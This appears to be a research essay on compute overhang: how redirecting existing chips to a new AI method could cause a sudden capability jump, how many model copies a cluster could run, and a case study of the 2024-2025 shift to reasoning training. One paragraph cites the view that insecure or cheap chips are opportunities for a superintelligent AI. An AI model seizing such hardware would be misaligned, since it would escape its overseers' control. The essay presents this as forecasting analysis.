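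The objection does identify a real measurement problem. Companies rarely publish what each part of their computing earns, and nobody knows the value of a method that doesn't exist yet, so a forecaster has to guess at both. But the total number of chips limits how far off the resulting estimate of available compute can be. In the example, even a method valuable enough to displace every other use could run on only 10 million chips, ten times as many as are idle.

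## When redirected compute produces a sudden jump

Moving chips to a new method doesn't by itself make AI better. Redirected compute causes a sudden jump only if five conditions hold:

1. Researchers can show that the method works using little compute.
2. The method's results improve with more compute.
3. Its users can move much more compute to it within the redirection window.
4. The method is worth at least as much as the move costs, including the work the chips stop doing.
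5. Nothing else holds the method back, such as a shortage of data.

None of these conditions requires idle chips. Idle chips that already have power are quicker and cheaper to redeploy, but busy chips can also be redeployed in time and at an acceptable cost, as some of Sora's apparently were.

### Testing a method on little compute

The jump factor depends as much on the size of the first successful test as on the number of chips available afterwards. In the invented example, researchers tested their method on 10,000 chips and could then use 7 million, so the factor was 700. If the method had needed 1 million chips to show promise, the factor would have been 7.

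In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman points out that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or become the best choice, only at larger scales. A researcher with a small cluster might try such a method, find it no better than the existing one, and drop it. A company that already runs very large jobs could discover the method, but it would then be using much of its compute on the method from the start.

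This rules out a large jump for methods that look useless at small scale. It doesn't show that most methods are like that, and researchers have an obvious reason to look for ideas they can test with little compute. A small test can also build on someone else's large training run. Reasoning training, which from 2024 taught existing models to work through problems step by step, could be tried using compute only for the additional training, because developers had already trained the underlying models.

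### What 700 times more compute buys

The results of AI training often follow roughly the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount to a score. If *b* is the gain from one tenfold increase and *J* is the jump factor, then

gain = *b* × log₁₀ *J*.

If each tenfold increase in compute adds five points to a test score, 700 times more compute adds about 14 points, because the base-10 logarithm of 700 is about 2.85. A forecaster who counted only the idle chips would have expected 100 times more compute, which adds 10 points. Leaving out six million busy chips lowers the forecast by only about four points, so for training, the choice between the two notions matters less than the chip totals suggest.

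Second Thoughts reports that the world's installed AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, growth by a factor of 700, or almost three tenfold increases, takes five and a half years, and one month adds only about 10%. Nearly all the compute for such a jump within a month therefore has to come from chips that already exist.

Equal gains in a score also don't have to bring equal gains in what a system can do. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never finish a hundred-step task without a mistake, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so in nine attempts out of ten. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence probably has thresholds of this kind. They write that the change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual in human terms but quick in evolutionary terms,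 and that other animals had no time to adapt to what followed. One evolutionary history is weak evidence about where the thresholds for AI might be, but it does show that a modest gain on a logarithmic scale could have large effects.

### Getting the chips in time

Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, which can't simply reassign it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that this compute may be going to smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and AI for images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendations.

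Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. This breakdown helps predict how much compute one of them could redirect within a month.

Training needs fast connections between chips, which further limits how many can be redeployed. The laboratory in the earlier example could move 300,000 inference chips to a method it had tested on 10,000. If only 100,000 of them were on one fast network, its jump factor for a single training run would be 10 instead of 30. That is much less than 700, but a tenfold increase within weeks is still sudden.

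### Deciding whether the move is worth it

Redirecting compute has a high opportunity cost when compute is scarce. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that leading laboratories feared they had spent too little on compute. Some had underestimated demand, and others had failed to secure enough power, chips or data center space. A company short of compute loses revenue when it takes chips away from its customers, so it would seem to have little compute worth redirecting.

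However, a new method can sometimes take over the old work. If it answers the same customers' questions just as well with half as many chips, the laboratory can switch all its customers to it and free half of its inference chips without losing any revenue. The opportunity cost of those chips is then zero, even though they were fully in use the day before. A method that is useful only for something different, such as designing proteins, doesn't free any chips this way.

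Owners have to decide whether to move their chips to a new method before anyone knows how well it works at scale. Suppose the method has a 10% chance of being worth $12 per chip-hour and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is then $1.20 per chip-hour. In the invented example, that covers the $0.50 cost of using an idle chip but not the $1.50 cost of interrupting low-value work, so owners would move only the million idle chips. If the method worked on those chips, its value would rise to $12, and moving all ten million chips would be worthwhile.

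Idle chips are especially important here because they allow a large test of the new method that could justify interrupting other work. A laboratory could also run the test on chips it already sets aside for experiments. This would displace another experiment, but most of those are also uncertain to succeed, and the laboratory may well prefer to test the new method if its early results are good.

### Data, engineering and the length of a run

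Even with enough chips, a large training run can be short of data. According to a reader's comment under Stein-Perlman's article, a model three times bigger takes nine times as much compute to train, because larger models are usually trained on more data too. By this rule of thumb, a run with 700 times the compute would train a model about 26 times bigger on about 26 times as much data. A laboratory that had tested its method on a trillion tokens would need about 26 trillion.

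That is a serious obstacle for a method that learns from human writing, but a much smaller one for a method that makes its own practice material, such as math problems with answers a computer can check, because extra compute then produces extra data. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, a leading company uses 20% of its compute to generate training data.

Engineering takes time as well. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic's attempts to free up computing capacity accidentally made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse at least three times, and one fault lasted more than a month. Anthropic was only adjusting a product it already knew well. Engineers moving a whole cluster to an unfamiliar method should expect more trouble, and if the compute is available for only a month, a month-long problem would take up all of that time.

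After a laboratory redirects its chips, the training run still has to finish. Each step of training depends on the previous one, so adding chips shortens a run only up to a point. A laboratory might redirect its chips in a day and then wait three months for the improved model. People outside the laboratory might not notice the delay, since they would see nothing until the company released the model.

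Stein-Perlman adds that laboratories learn from runs of intermediate size. He writes that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Settings that work at one size can fail at ten times that size, and some software faults appear only when very many chips are working together. He doesn't know how much the smaller run would help. At one extreme, a model's abilities would depend only on its training compute, so a laboratory could skip straight to the largest run. At the other, additional spending would be almost worthless once a run was much larger than any before it. He expects the truth to be in between.

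Under the logarithmic rule, a large jump in compute can improve results even if most of the compute is wasted. Suppose a laboratory has tested a method with 10²⁵ operations and goes directly to 10²⁸, but wastes 90% of the compute through inexperience. The result is as good as that of an efficient run of 10²⁷, so the laboratory still gets the benefit of two of the three tenfold increases. Doing runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ first, at two months each, would delay the largest run by four months, so a laboratory in a hurry might reasonably accept the waste. If inexperience wasted 99.9% of the compute, however, the large run would be no better than the original test.

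### Copies of a trained model

Running more copies of a finished model avoids most of these problems. The copies need no more training data and don't have to exchange results at every step, and their number grows in proportion to the hardware rather than with its logarithm. Seven million chips can run seven times as many copies as one million, if they suit the model equally well. A forecaster who counts only idle chips will therefore underestimate the number of copies by much more than the gains from training.

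As Yudkowsky and Soares noted, the cluster that trained a model is free to run copies once training ends. A count of idle chips on the day before would leave it out. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, estimated how many copies such a cluster could run, using Meta's language model Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens per second from a model of that size. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, one chip can serve 50 copies. Meta's training cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, so it could run

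(2,000 ÷ 40) × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies.

devrandom, a pseudonymous forum writer, assumed that the same ratio would hold for a model at the level of AGI. The main support for this was a comparison of training data. Llama 3 had about 15 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a person takes in perhaps 6 × 10¹⁵ bits through the senses in twenty years. Those amounts differ by a factor of thirty, but devrandom considered them close enough for today's ratio to be a useful guide.

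A common approximation shows why the amount of data matters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. In the time it takes to train on *D* tokens, the same cluster could therefore generate about 3*D* tokens if it worked equally efficiently. If training lasts *T* seconds and each copy needs *s* tokens per second, the number of copies is

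3*D* ÷ (*T* × *s*).

The model's size cancels out of the estimate of how many copies its training cluster can run. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in thirty days could then run about 430,000 copies at 40 tokens per second each, or about 1.3 million if the training took ten days. Larger models usually train on more data, so future clusters could run more copies of their models, unless training runs also became longer.

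The weak point is the assumption of equal efficiency. In the comments, jacob_cannell objected that memory limits the number of copies more than computing speed does. All copies on a machine can share the model's parameters, but each needs its own working memory for the text it is processing. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, which leaves 500 gigabytes for 400 copies, or 1.25 gigabytes each. At about a third of a megabyte per token, each copy can hold roughly 4,000 tokens, a few pages of text. If each copy had to hold 100,000 tokens, as it might on a long programming job, only 15 would fit on the machine, and the whole cluster could run about 45,000 copies.

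devrandom replied that a model needing more memory would also need more GPUs for training, so the ratio would stay about the same. jacob_cannell answered that training and inference use memory differently. In training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once. When generating text, it has to produce one token after another, so it stays fully busy only by serving many copies, each with its own working memory. Another participant, judging from the prices that AI companies charge, thought that generating text was only three to ten times less efficient than reading it. Applied to the 430,000 copies from a thirty-day run, that leaves roughly 40,000 to 140,000. The memory objection removes much of the million, but what remains is still a large number of copies to appear on hardware that had no spare capacity the day before.

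devrandom later had doubts too. A comment in *All of devrandom's Comments + Replies* judges the scenario less likely after OpenAI's "o" series of reasoning models, because the first AGI might need a great deal of inference compute, which would mean "much less overhang". If a model uses a hundred times as many tokens on each task, the cluster can run as many copies as before, but they finish only a hundredth as many tasks. In terms of finished work, 1.2 million copies would be worth 12,000.

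This high cost probably wouldn't last. Luke Emberson and David Roodman's September 2026 report, summarized on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had been falling about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cost disadvantage would disappear in less than two years, but the amount of work a dollar buys would grow by only about 24% in a month. Expensive inference would therefore spread the increase in completed work over many months, making it much less sudden.

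The stock of hardware has also grown since 2024. The same page summarizes an estimate by Jason Li that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time, or billions based on efficient open models. The estimate ignores what the chips are already being used for, so it is an upper limit on the copies that redirection could produce, and reaching it would require stopping all other work on those chips.

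The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much useful work they can do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares the tokens that OpenAI's models process in a day with the tokens a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. It estimates about 7 million digital workers, though its abstract gives the figure as tens of millions. Both figures count only tasks that AI could already do. Commenters on devrandom's post doubted that a hundred thousand copies of one model would be as clever as a much better model, and one pointed out that the world already has eight billion human minds.

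A laboratory may not want to fill its chips with copies of an AI researcher. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that AI researchers would compete with their own experiments for compute. If their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, the laboratory should use the chips only for experiments. In AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027, a leading company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at fifty times human thinking speed. These copies use only 6% of the company's compute, while 35% goes to experiments.

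### If the new method needs very little compute

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like the human brain, expects redirection to matter much less for training. In 2025 he argued that language models will never become AGI and that a different kind of algorithm will. He guessed that this algorithm could reach human level on something like a single gaming GPU, even when training from scratch, and with a thousandth of the compute developers used to train language models in 2022.

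GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do a thousandth of that, 2 × 10²², in about 14 hours, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could get enough hardware to try. The researchers who first got the algorithm to work might already have all the chips they needed for a full training run. The jump factor for training could then be close to 1, with the improvement coming almost entirely from the algorithm.

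The number of chips would still limit the number of copies. If each copy needs one chip, one million copies could run on the idle chips in the invented example and seven million on the redeployable ones. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. He includes chips that nobody has yet hacked, secured or made much more expensive to rent among the opportunities open to a superintelligent AI, and many busy chips fit that description.

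Idle machines would matter more if a copy of the AI could fit on a gaming GPU. Second Thoughts reports that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. Many of these sit idle for much of the day, like the machines that Folding@home used. In Byrnes's scenario, a count of idle machines would therefore be a better estimate of how many copies could run than it is for today's large models.

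The argument depends heavily on his low estimate of the hardware one copy needs. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treated the amount of computation in the human brain as an upper bound. He described the opposing view that the first human-level AIs will only just reach that level on the world's biggest clusters. If that view is right, a cluster could at first run only one copy of its new AI, and the number of copies would not jump until the software became more efficient.

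Memory could also limit the number of copies. One reader noted that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Seven million H100s could then hold only 5,600 separate copies. Copies of today's models can share their parameters, but brain-like AIs that each kept learning from their own experience would gradually diverge and could no longer share them.

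Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long expected fairly smooth progress, would object, much as the reading group on Bostrom's book did, that developers will copy and speed up their AIs earlier to make up for the faults of weaker systems. Byrnes replies that progress can be smooth only if something slows it down throughout, and he can't see what that would be for a brain-like algorithm. His reply is reasonable, but nobody has built such an algorithm, so its hardware needs and obstacles are guesses.

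### Physical headroom

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the opposite situation, in which software may get ahead of the hardware needed to run it. His main subject is AI that helps develop better AI, for which he calculates a "reproduction number" similar to an epidemic's. When this number is above 1, each improvement in AI makes further improvements easier, and this more than offsets the growing difficulty of research. In the basic model, extra compute can speed up progress without changing the number.

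Hardware comes in as a limit on which systems developers can actually run. Burtsev defines physical headroom at the moment when software alone would have reached AGI:

*F* = *C*<sub>phys</sub> ÷ *C*<sub>req</sub>.

Here *C*<sub>phys</sub> is the effective compute that the available infrastructure can support, and *C*<sub>req</sub> is the amount AGI requires. For illustration, he assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that capacity grows by about 25% a year, far more slowly than it has recently.

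In his scenario, software would take almost twelve years to get from AGI to superintelligence, and capacity would grow about nineteenfold in that time. With a headroom of 8, capacity reaches roughly 150 times the AGI requirement, so hardware causes no delay. With a headroom of 2, capacity reaches only about 38 times the requirement, and superintelligence arrives nearly four years later. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough hardware even for AGI, which arrives about a year late.

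Burtsev's measure of capacity, *C*<sub>phys</sub>, differs substantially from idle compute. It depends on power, cooling, networking and buildings, so it excludes uninstalled chips. It counts chips in use in full, ignoring the work they are doing and the time and cost of switching them. It therefore equals redeployable compute only if the new AI is worth more than every other use of the chips and all their owners can switch in time.

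In the invented example, the choice of which chips to count can change the outcome. Suppose the headroom is 8 when all ten million chips count. If only the seven million redeployable chips count, it is 5.6, which is just enough for hardware to keep up with software. If only the million idle chips count, it is 0.8, and AGI is delayed. The laboratory that owns 600,000 chips would have a headroom of only 0.48 if it couldn't rent more, even if it stopped all its other work.

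## A test case: the shift to reasoning training in 2024 and 2025

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, reasoning training was a small stage added to the end of ordinary training. Ten months later, xAI claimed to be doing it at the same scale as ordinary training. Such fast growth makes it a good test of whether a new method can grow quickly by taking over chips already in use.

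Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores. The tasks are problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number in mathematics or code that has to pass a set of tests. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its working, and a program gives a point to each correct one. DeepSeek's software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then adjusts the model to make the right answers, including their working, more likely. Without being taught any particular way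 of reasoning, the model wrote longer answers as training went on, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

Writing those answers is the same kind of work as inference, so chips that have been serving customers can easily switch to that part of the training.

### From o1 to Grok 4

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It released an early version, o1-preview, the same day and the full o1 in December. On that year's AIME, a difficult math competition for American high-school students, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI reported that o1's scores rose steadily with more RL and with more time to think before answering.

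DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and later published what the training had cost. It first trained a version called R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. Including the preparation of some training examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* had earlier cited an estimate of around $1 million. Neither figure includes the underlying model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. By DeepSeek's accounting, reasoning training added about 5% to that cost.

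OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and wrote that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and reasoning at inference (OpenAI, 2025). Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) takes the training increase to mean ten times o1's RL compute, not its total training compute. OpenAI's chart included an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That version still solved about a quarter of the AIME problems, which a model with so little total training could hardly have done.

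xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), published in July, made the largest claim. xAI wrote that it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". Pre-training is the ordinary training that comes before RL. The run used over ten times more compute than before, and a co-founder of xAI, Jimmy Ba, put it at ten times the RL compute of any rival model, as R&D World reported. Most rivals keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't check his comparison.

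In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei explained that such growth was possible because every company was still spending little on RL, and spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for "huge gains". At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million pays for 1,000 chips for about three weeks. Amodei expected companies to quickly increase this spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. His dollar figures may be only illustrative, but DeepSeek's accounts put R1 within the range he gave.

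Whether the growth counts as sudden depends on the redirection window. The releases of o1 and o3 were four months apart, but OpenAI already had o1's scores in September, so the tenfold increase may have taken as long as seven months. Spread evenly, that is a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 per month. Measured from o1, the jump factor would be roughly 10 with a six-month window and less than 2 with a one-month window.

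### Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into a single score. The record was 130.0 in June 2024. In September, o1-preview scored 135.9 and the smaller o1-mini scored 136.6. o1 followed with 142.7 in December, and o3 with 147.1 in April 2025. The 90% confidence intervals for o1-mini, o1 and o3 don't overlap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the increases.

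The record therefore rose by 17 points in ten months. Epoch AI puts the pace for models without reasoning training at 6 points a year. At that pace, the record would have risen by 5 points in ten months, and the other 12 points would have taken two more years.

Still, in September 2026, Epoch AI described the record on the index as having advanced in a straight line since o1-preview, at 14 points a year. Denain and Barry's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), summarized in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A single burst of redirected compute would better explain a one-time jump in the record than two years of faster growth.

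The index also can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of other changes. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and o3 may have been trained with better problems and better software as well as more chips.

### Where the compute came from

The companies didn't say in their announcements what the chips had been used for before. The best public evidence on OpenAI is an Epoch AI estimate of how the company divided its compute in 2024, nearly all of which it rented. About $5 billion went to research and development and $1.8 billion to inference. According to a later Epoch AI summary, only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research.

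Epoch AI had no measurement of OpenAI's reasoning training and assumed that it took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model, presumably GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Epoch's highest estimate for GPT-4o was 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and 30% of that is 1.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek paid about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training, so at the same price a reasoning run of that size would have cost OpenAI about $30 million. A run ten times larger would cost $300 million, or $270 million more.

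OpenAI could have found that much compute in several ways:

| Possible source | Annual size | Share needed for an extra $270 million |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research in 2024 | about $4.5 billion | 6% |
| Growth in research compute, 2024 to 2025 | about $4 billion | 7% |
| Idle chips, if OpenAI had any | unknown | 4% of all its 2024 compute |

The growth figure comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, which gives OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research compute as $9 billion. Any one of the three sources would have been enough, and it isn't possible to tell from these figures which one OpenAI used.

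OpenAI's own research was probably its quickest source of compute for reasoning training, because a laboratory can stop an experiment within days, without signing a new contract or cutting off a customer. The GPT-4.5 training run also seems to have ended at the right time. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and probably ran from May to September 2024, and OpenAI announced o1 that September. Those chips were then free for other work. Some may have gone to o3, though this is a guess from the dates.

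DeepSeek's run used an even smaller share of the company's chips. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If so, the R1 run used about 1% of them at a time. He adds that companies use their other chips to develop ideas and sometimes to train larger models, so DeepSeek would have had to interrupt its own research to make the run almost a hundred times larger.

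New purchases are easiest to see at xAI. Colossus had 100,000 GPUs when it opened in September 2024 and more than 200,000 by May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If Grok 4's training occupied the whole cluster, about half the chips were recent additions. The other half had been there since September and had presumably been used for other work.

xAI's announcement leaves open how much it redirected. Besides more compute, it claims a sixfold gain in the efficiency of its training. If the tenfold increase includes that gain, doubling the cluster and multiplying by six already gives a factor of twelve, and RL didn't need a larger share of the cluster's time than before. If the tenfold increase refers to hardware alone, that share had to rise about fivefold, and xAI must have taken the time from other work.

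The case shows that the compute used for a new method can grow tenfold within months at companies that weren't known to have a reserve of idle chips. Idle chips may still have mattered, because OpenAI's run was small enough to fit on a few percent of its hardware. The run's small size also means that the case provides little evidence about how large a jump redeployable compute could support. A better test would be a method that needed half of a laboratory's chips at once, with a public record of what the laboratory stopped doing to supply them. Grok 4 comes closest, but it lacks such a record.

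### The method and the extra thinking time

Scale may also have mattered less than the method. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute. R1-Zero's results support this, since training on 512 chips raised its AIME score by 62 percentage points in about eight days.

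Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a more extreme example. Epoch AI estimates that its RL stage took less than 0.01% as much compute as its pre-training, yet it did well on reasoning tests. However, Microsoft had first trained it on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, so it benefited from RL that OpenAI had already done.

This argument is strongest for the step from GPT-4o to o1, where a small amount of RL changed what the model could do, so redirecting chips contributed little. The step from o1 to o3 used ten times more compute, so redirecting chips more plausibly explains that jump, although OpenAI surely improved the method too.

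Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that most of the early improvement from reasoning training came from letting models think for longer. In his example, reinforcement learning (RL) made the model somewhat better even when it used the same number of tokens. RL also taught the model to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved the results much more. Training used perhaps 1% more compute than for an ordinary model, while each answer used about 30 times as much.

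This would move the demand for compute from training to inference. Suppose a tenth of the answers OpenAI's customers received had become 30 times longer, with everything else unchanged. Inference would have needed 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 times as much compute. On the 2024 figures, that would have raised the annual bill from $1.8 billion to about $7 billion, an increase far larger than the extra $270 million for training. If reasoning models diverted chips from other work on a large scale, those chips probably went to inference.

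OpenAI's results show how much extra inference could improve a model's score without new training. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when another program chose among 1,000. A laboratory could have reached 93% the same day by redirecting chips to inference, but only for a few users, because each problem took a thousand times as many attempts.

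### How much RL buys

Ord also compares the gains from equal increases in RL and inference compute. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, so ten times more RL improves performance about as much as three times more inference.

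In the formula for the gain from a jump, *b* would be about 16 points on this test for each tenfold increase in RL compute, which is the increase o3 received. With a threefold increase, OpenAI would still have gained about 8 points. Even a large error in counting the available chips would therefore have changed the forecast by an amount that OpenAI could make up by having the model think longer.

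Each major GPT model from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the one before. Ord cites estimates that such an increase improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation through RL alone would take about a million times more RL compute.

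These calculations depend on a few curves that OpenAI published without numbers on the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a 2026 reply to Ord, calls the data thin and argues that RL has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. xAI's claimed sixfold gain is consistent with that, though xAI was reporting on its own work. Epoch AI also points out that RL can teach a model tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking time. More inference compute can't replace training for those tasks.

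### Whether the catch-up has ended

Ord and Epoch AI agree that RL could grow so quickly at first because it used little compute relative to pre-training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. At that point, a laboratory that moved all of its pre-training compute to RL could only double the amount RL uses.

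Epoch AI expected RL to reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026. It estimated that R1 used 6 × 10²³ operations for RL, while the largest runs used more than 10²⁶ in total, at least 170 times as many. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close a 170-fold gap in seven to eleven months. After that, Epoch AI expected RL to grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Growth could also stall earlier if developers ran out of problems, since RL needs many that are difficult, varied and have checkable answers.

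In 2025, OpenAI also seems to have been held back by not knowing how to use redeployable chips for a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's research budget was growing. One reason was that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to use much more compute productively after pre-training, and it didn't want to fall behind competitors while working that out.

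xAI said that Grok 4 reached equal scale between RL and pre-training in July 2025. That October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it, with perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL left. The rise in the record index score has not slowed since, which is evidence against a sudden end to progress. RL's catch-up with pre-training may still have ended, because more efficient RL, larger pre-training runs, longer thinking and new chips could all have kept the record rising. The index measures only what the finished models can do, so it can't separate these causes.

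Additional compute now comes from renting or buying more hardware. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That increase is close to the fourfold annual growth expected after the catch-up. It works out to about 10% a month, much slower than the growth in RL compute between o1 and o3.

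## How the market for surplus compute changes the size of a jump

A company with more chips than it needs can leave them idle or rent them out. Either way, they are surplus compute, meaning capacity that the owner doesn't need at the going price. Renting them out leaves none idle, but for a valuable new method, it mostly makes the chips more expensive to get rather than removing the hardware overhang.

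### How surplus chips find users

In the invented world of 10 million chips, one million were idle. Suppose those chips used to make clips for a video app that has lost its audience, and that the going rent is $1 per chip-hour. The owners find no other customers at $1, because everybody with work worth that much already has enough chips. Any rent above the running cost of about 30 cents is better than nothing, so the owners start cutting the price. At 80 cents, an animation studio rents some of the chips. At 60 cents, several university groups rent more, and at 50 cents other users rent the rest.

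Tenants elsewhere ask for the lower rent when they renew their contracts, so 50 cents soon becomes the going rate. The price of compute falls or rises until all the capacity on offer has a user, which economists call market clearing.

Rents for Nvidia's B200, a newer and faster chip than the H100, followed a similar pattern in 2026. According to *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026), an article on the German site finanzen.net, the rent for short-term use fell 31% in three weeks, from $6.11 an hour on May 30 to $4.22 on June 21. One reason was that companies had found AI more expensive than they expected. Uber, for example, had spent its whole AI budget for 2026 by April and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. By August, B200 rents had risen to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The two articles use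 different price trackers, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but demand seems to have recovered within about two months.

### The jump after the idle chips are gone

In the example, renting out every idle chip leaves the redeployable stock at 7 million chips and the jump factor at 700. The new method is worth $4 per chip-hour, and the least valuable work on the newly rented chips is worth about 50 cents, so the method's inventor can outbid the new renters, along with the companies doing low-value work and inference. A forecaster who counts only idle compute would predict no jump.

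The market can affect the jump in other ways as well:

| What happens | Chips running the method | Jump factor | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners rent out the idle million | 7 million | 700 | Higher price |
| Contracts lock up 3 million chips | 4 million | 400 | Smaller jump |
| Two equal bidders split the chips | 3.5 million each | 350 each | Two companies share the jump |
| Low rents lead buyers to order 2 million fewer chips | 5 million | 500 | Smaller jump |
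| Cheap rents help researchers prove the method on 5,000 chips | 7 million | 1,400 | Larger jump from a lower start |

The higher price matters most for weak methods. Before the owners found tenants, a newcomer could use each of the first million chips for only the switching cost of 50 cents an hour. Now the newcomer also has to pay 50 cents in rent, which brings the total to $1. A method worth 80 cents per chip-hour could have used a million chips before the price rose, but now it can't use any.

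Market clearing can also hinder tests of an uncertain method. The earlier long shot is worth $1.20 per chip-hour on average, which leaves 70 cents for rent after the cost of switching. Its backers could afford a large test at a rent of 50 cents but not at $1.

The main problem for the method worth $4 is finding the money. The inference companies won't give up their chips for less than $3 an hour, because the chips already earn them that much. The chips are identical, so every other owner can hold out for $3 too. All 7 million would then cost $21 million an hour, or about $15 billion for 30 days. If the inventor could bargain with each owner separately, it could pay 50 cents for the first million chips, $1 for the next 2 million and $3 for the last 4 million, a total of $14.5 million an hour. At a single price of $3, the other $6.5 million is a windfall for the owners who would have accepted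 less. The method still earns 50 cents per chip-hour at that price, after rent and switching costs, so the move is worthwhile for anyone who can finance it.

Few companies could. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or about $4.3 million an hour, once SpaceX has delivered all the compute. With the same rent budget, the inventor in the example could get 3 million chips at just over $1 an hour each. To get more, it would have to raise its offer to $3 an hour for every chip, and it could then rent only 1.4 million. It would stop at 3 million chips, with a jump factor of 300. A lender might provide the rest of the money, but only if somebody could convince it within the redirection window.

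Rents limit a jump mainly when one company has the method and other companies have the chips. If the method is public, the inference companies can switch their own chips to it and keep the profit, and no one has to raise $21 million an hour.

Contracts also matter less for a public method, because tenants can switch the chips they rent to it. The 3 million locked chips in the table are unavailable to the inventor only because their tenants don't have the method and won't sublet. An inventor who could persuade them to sublet could use those chips for a price.

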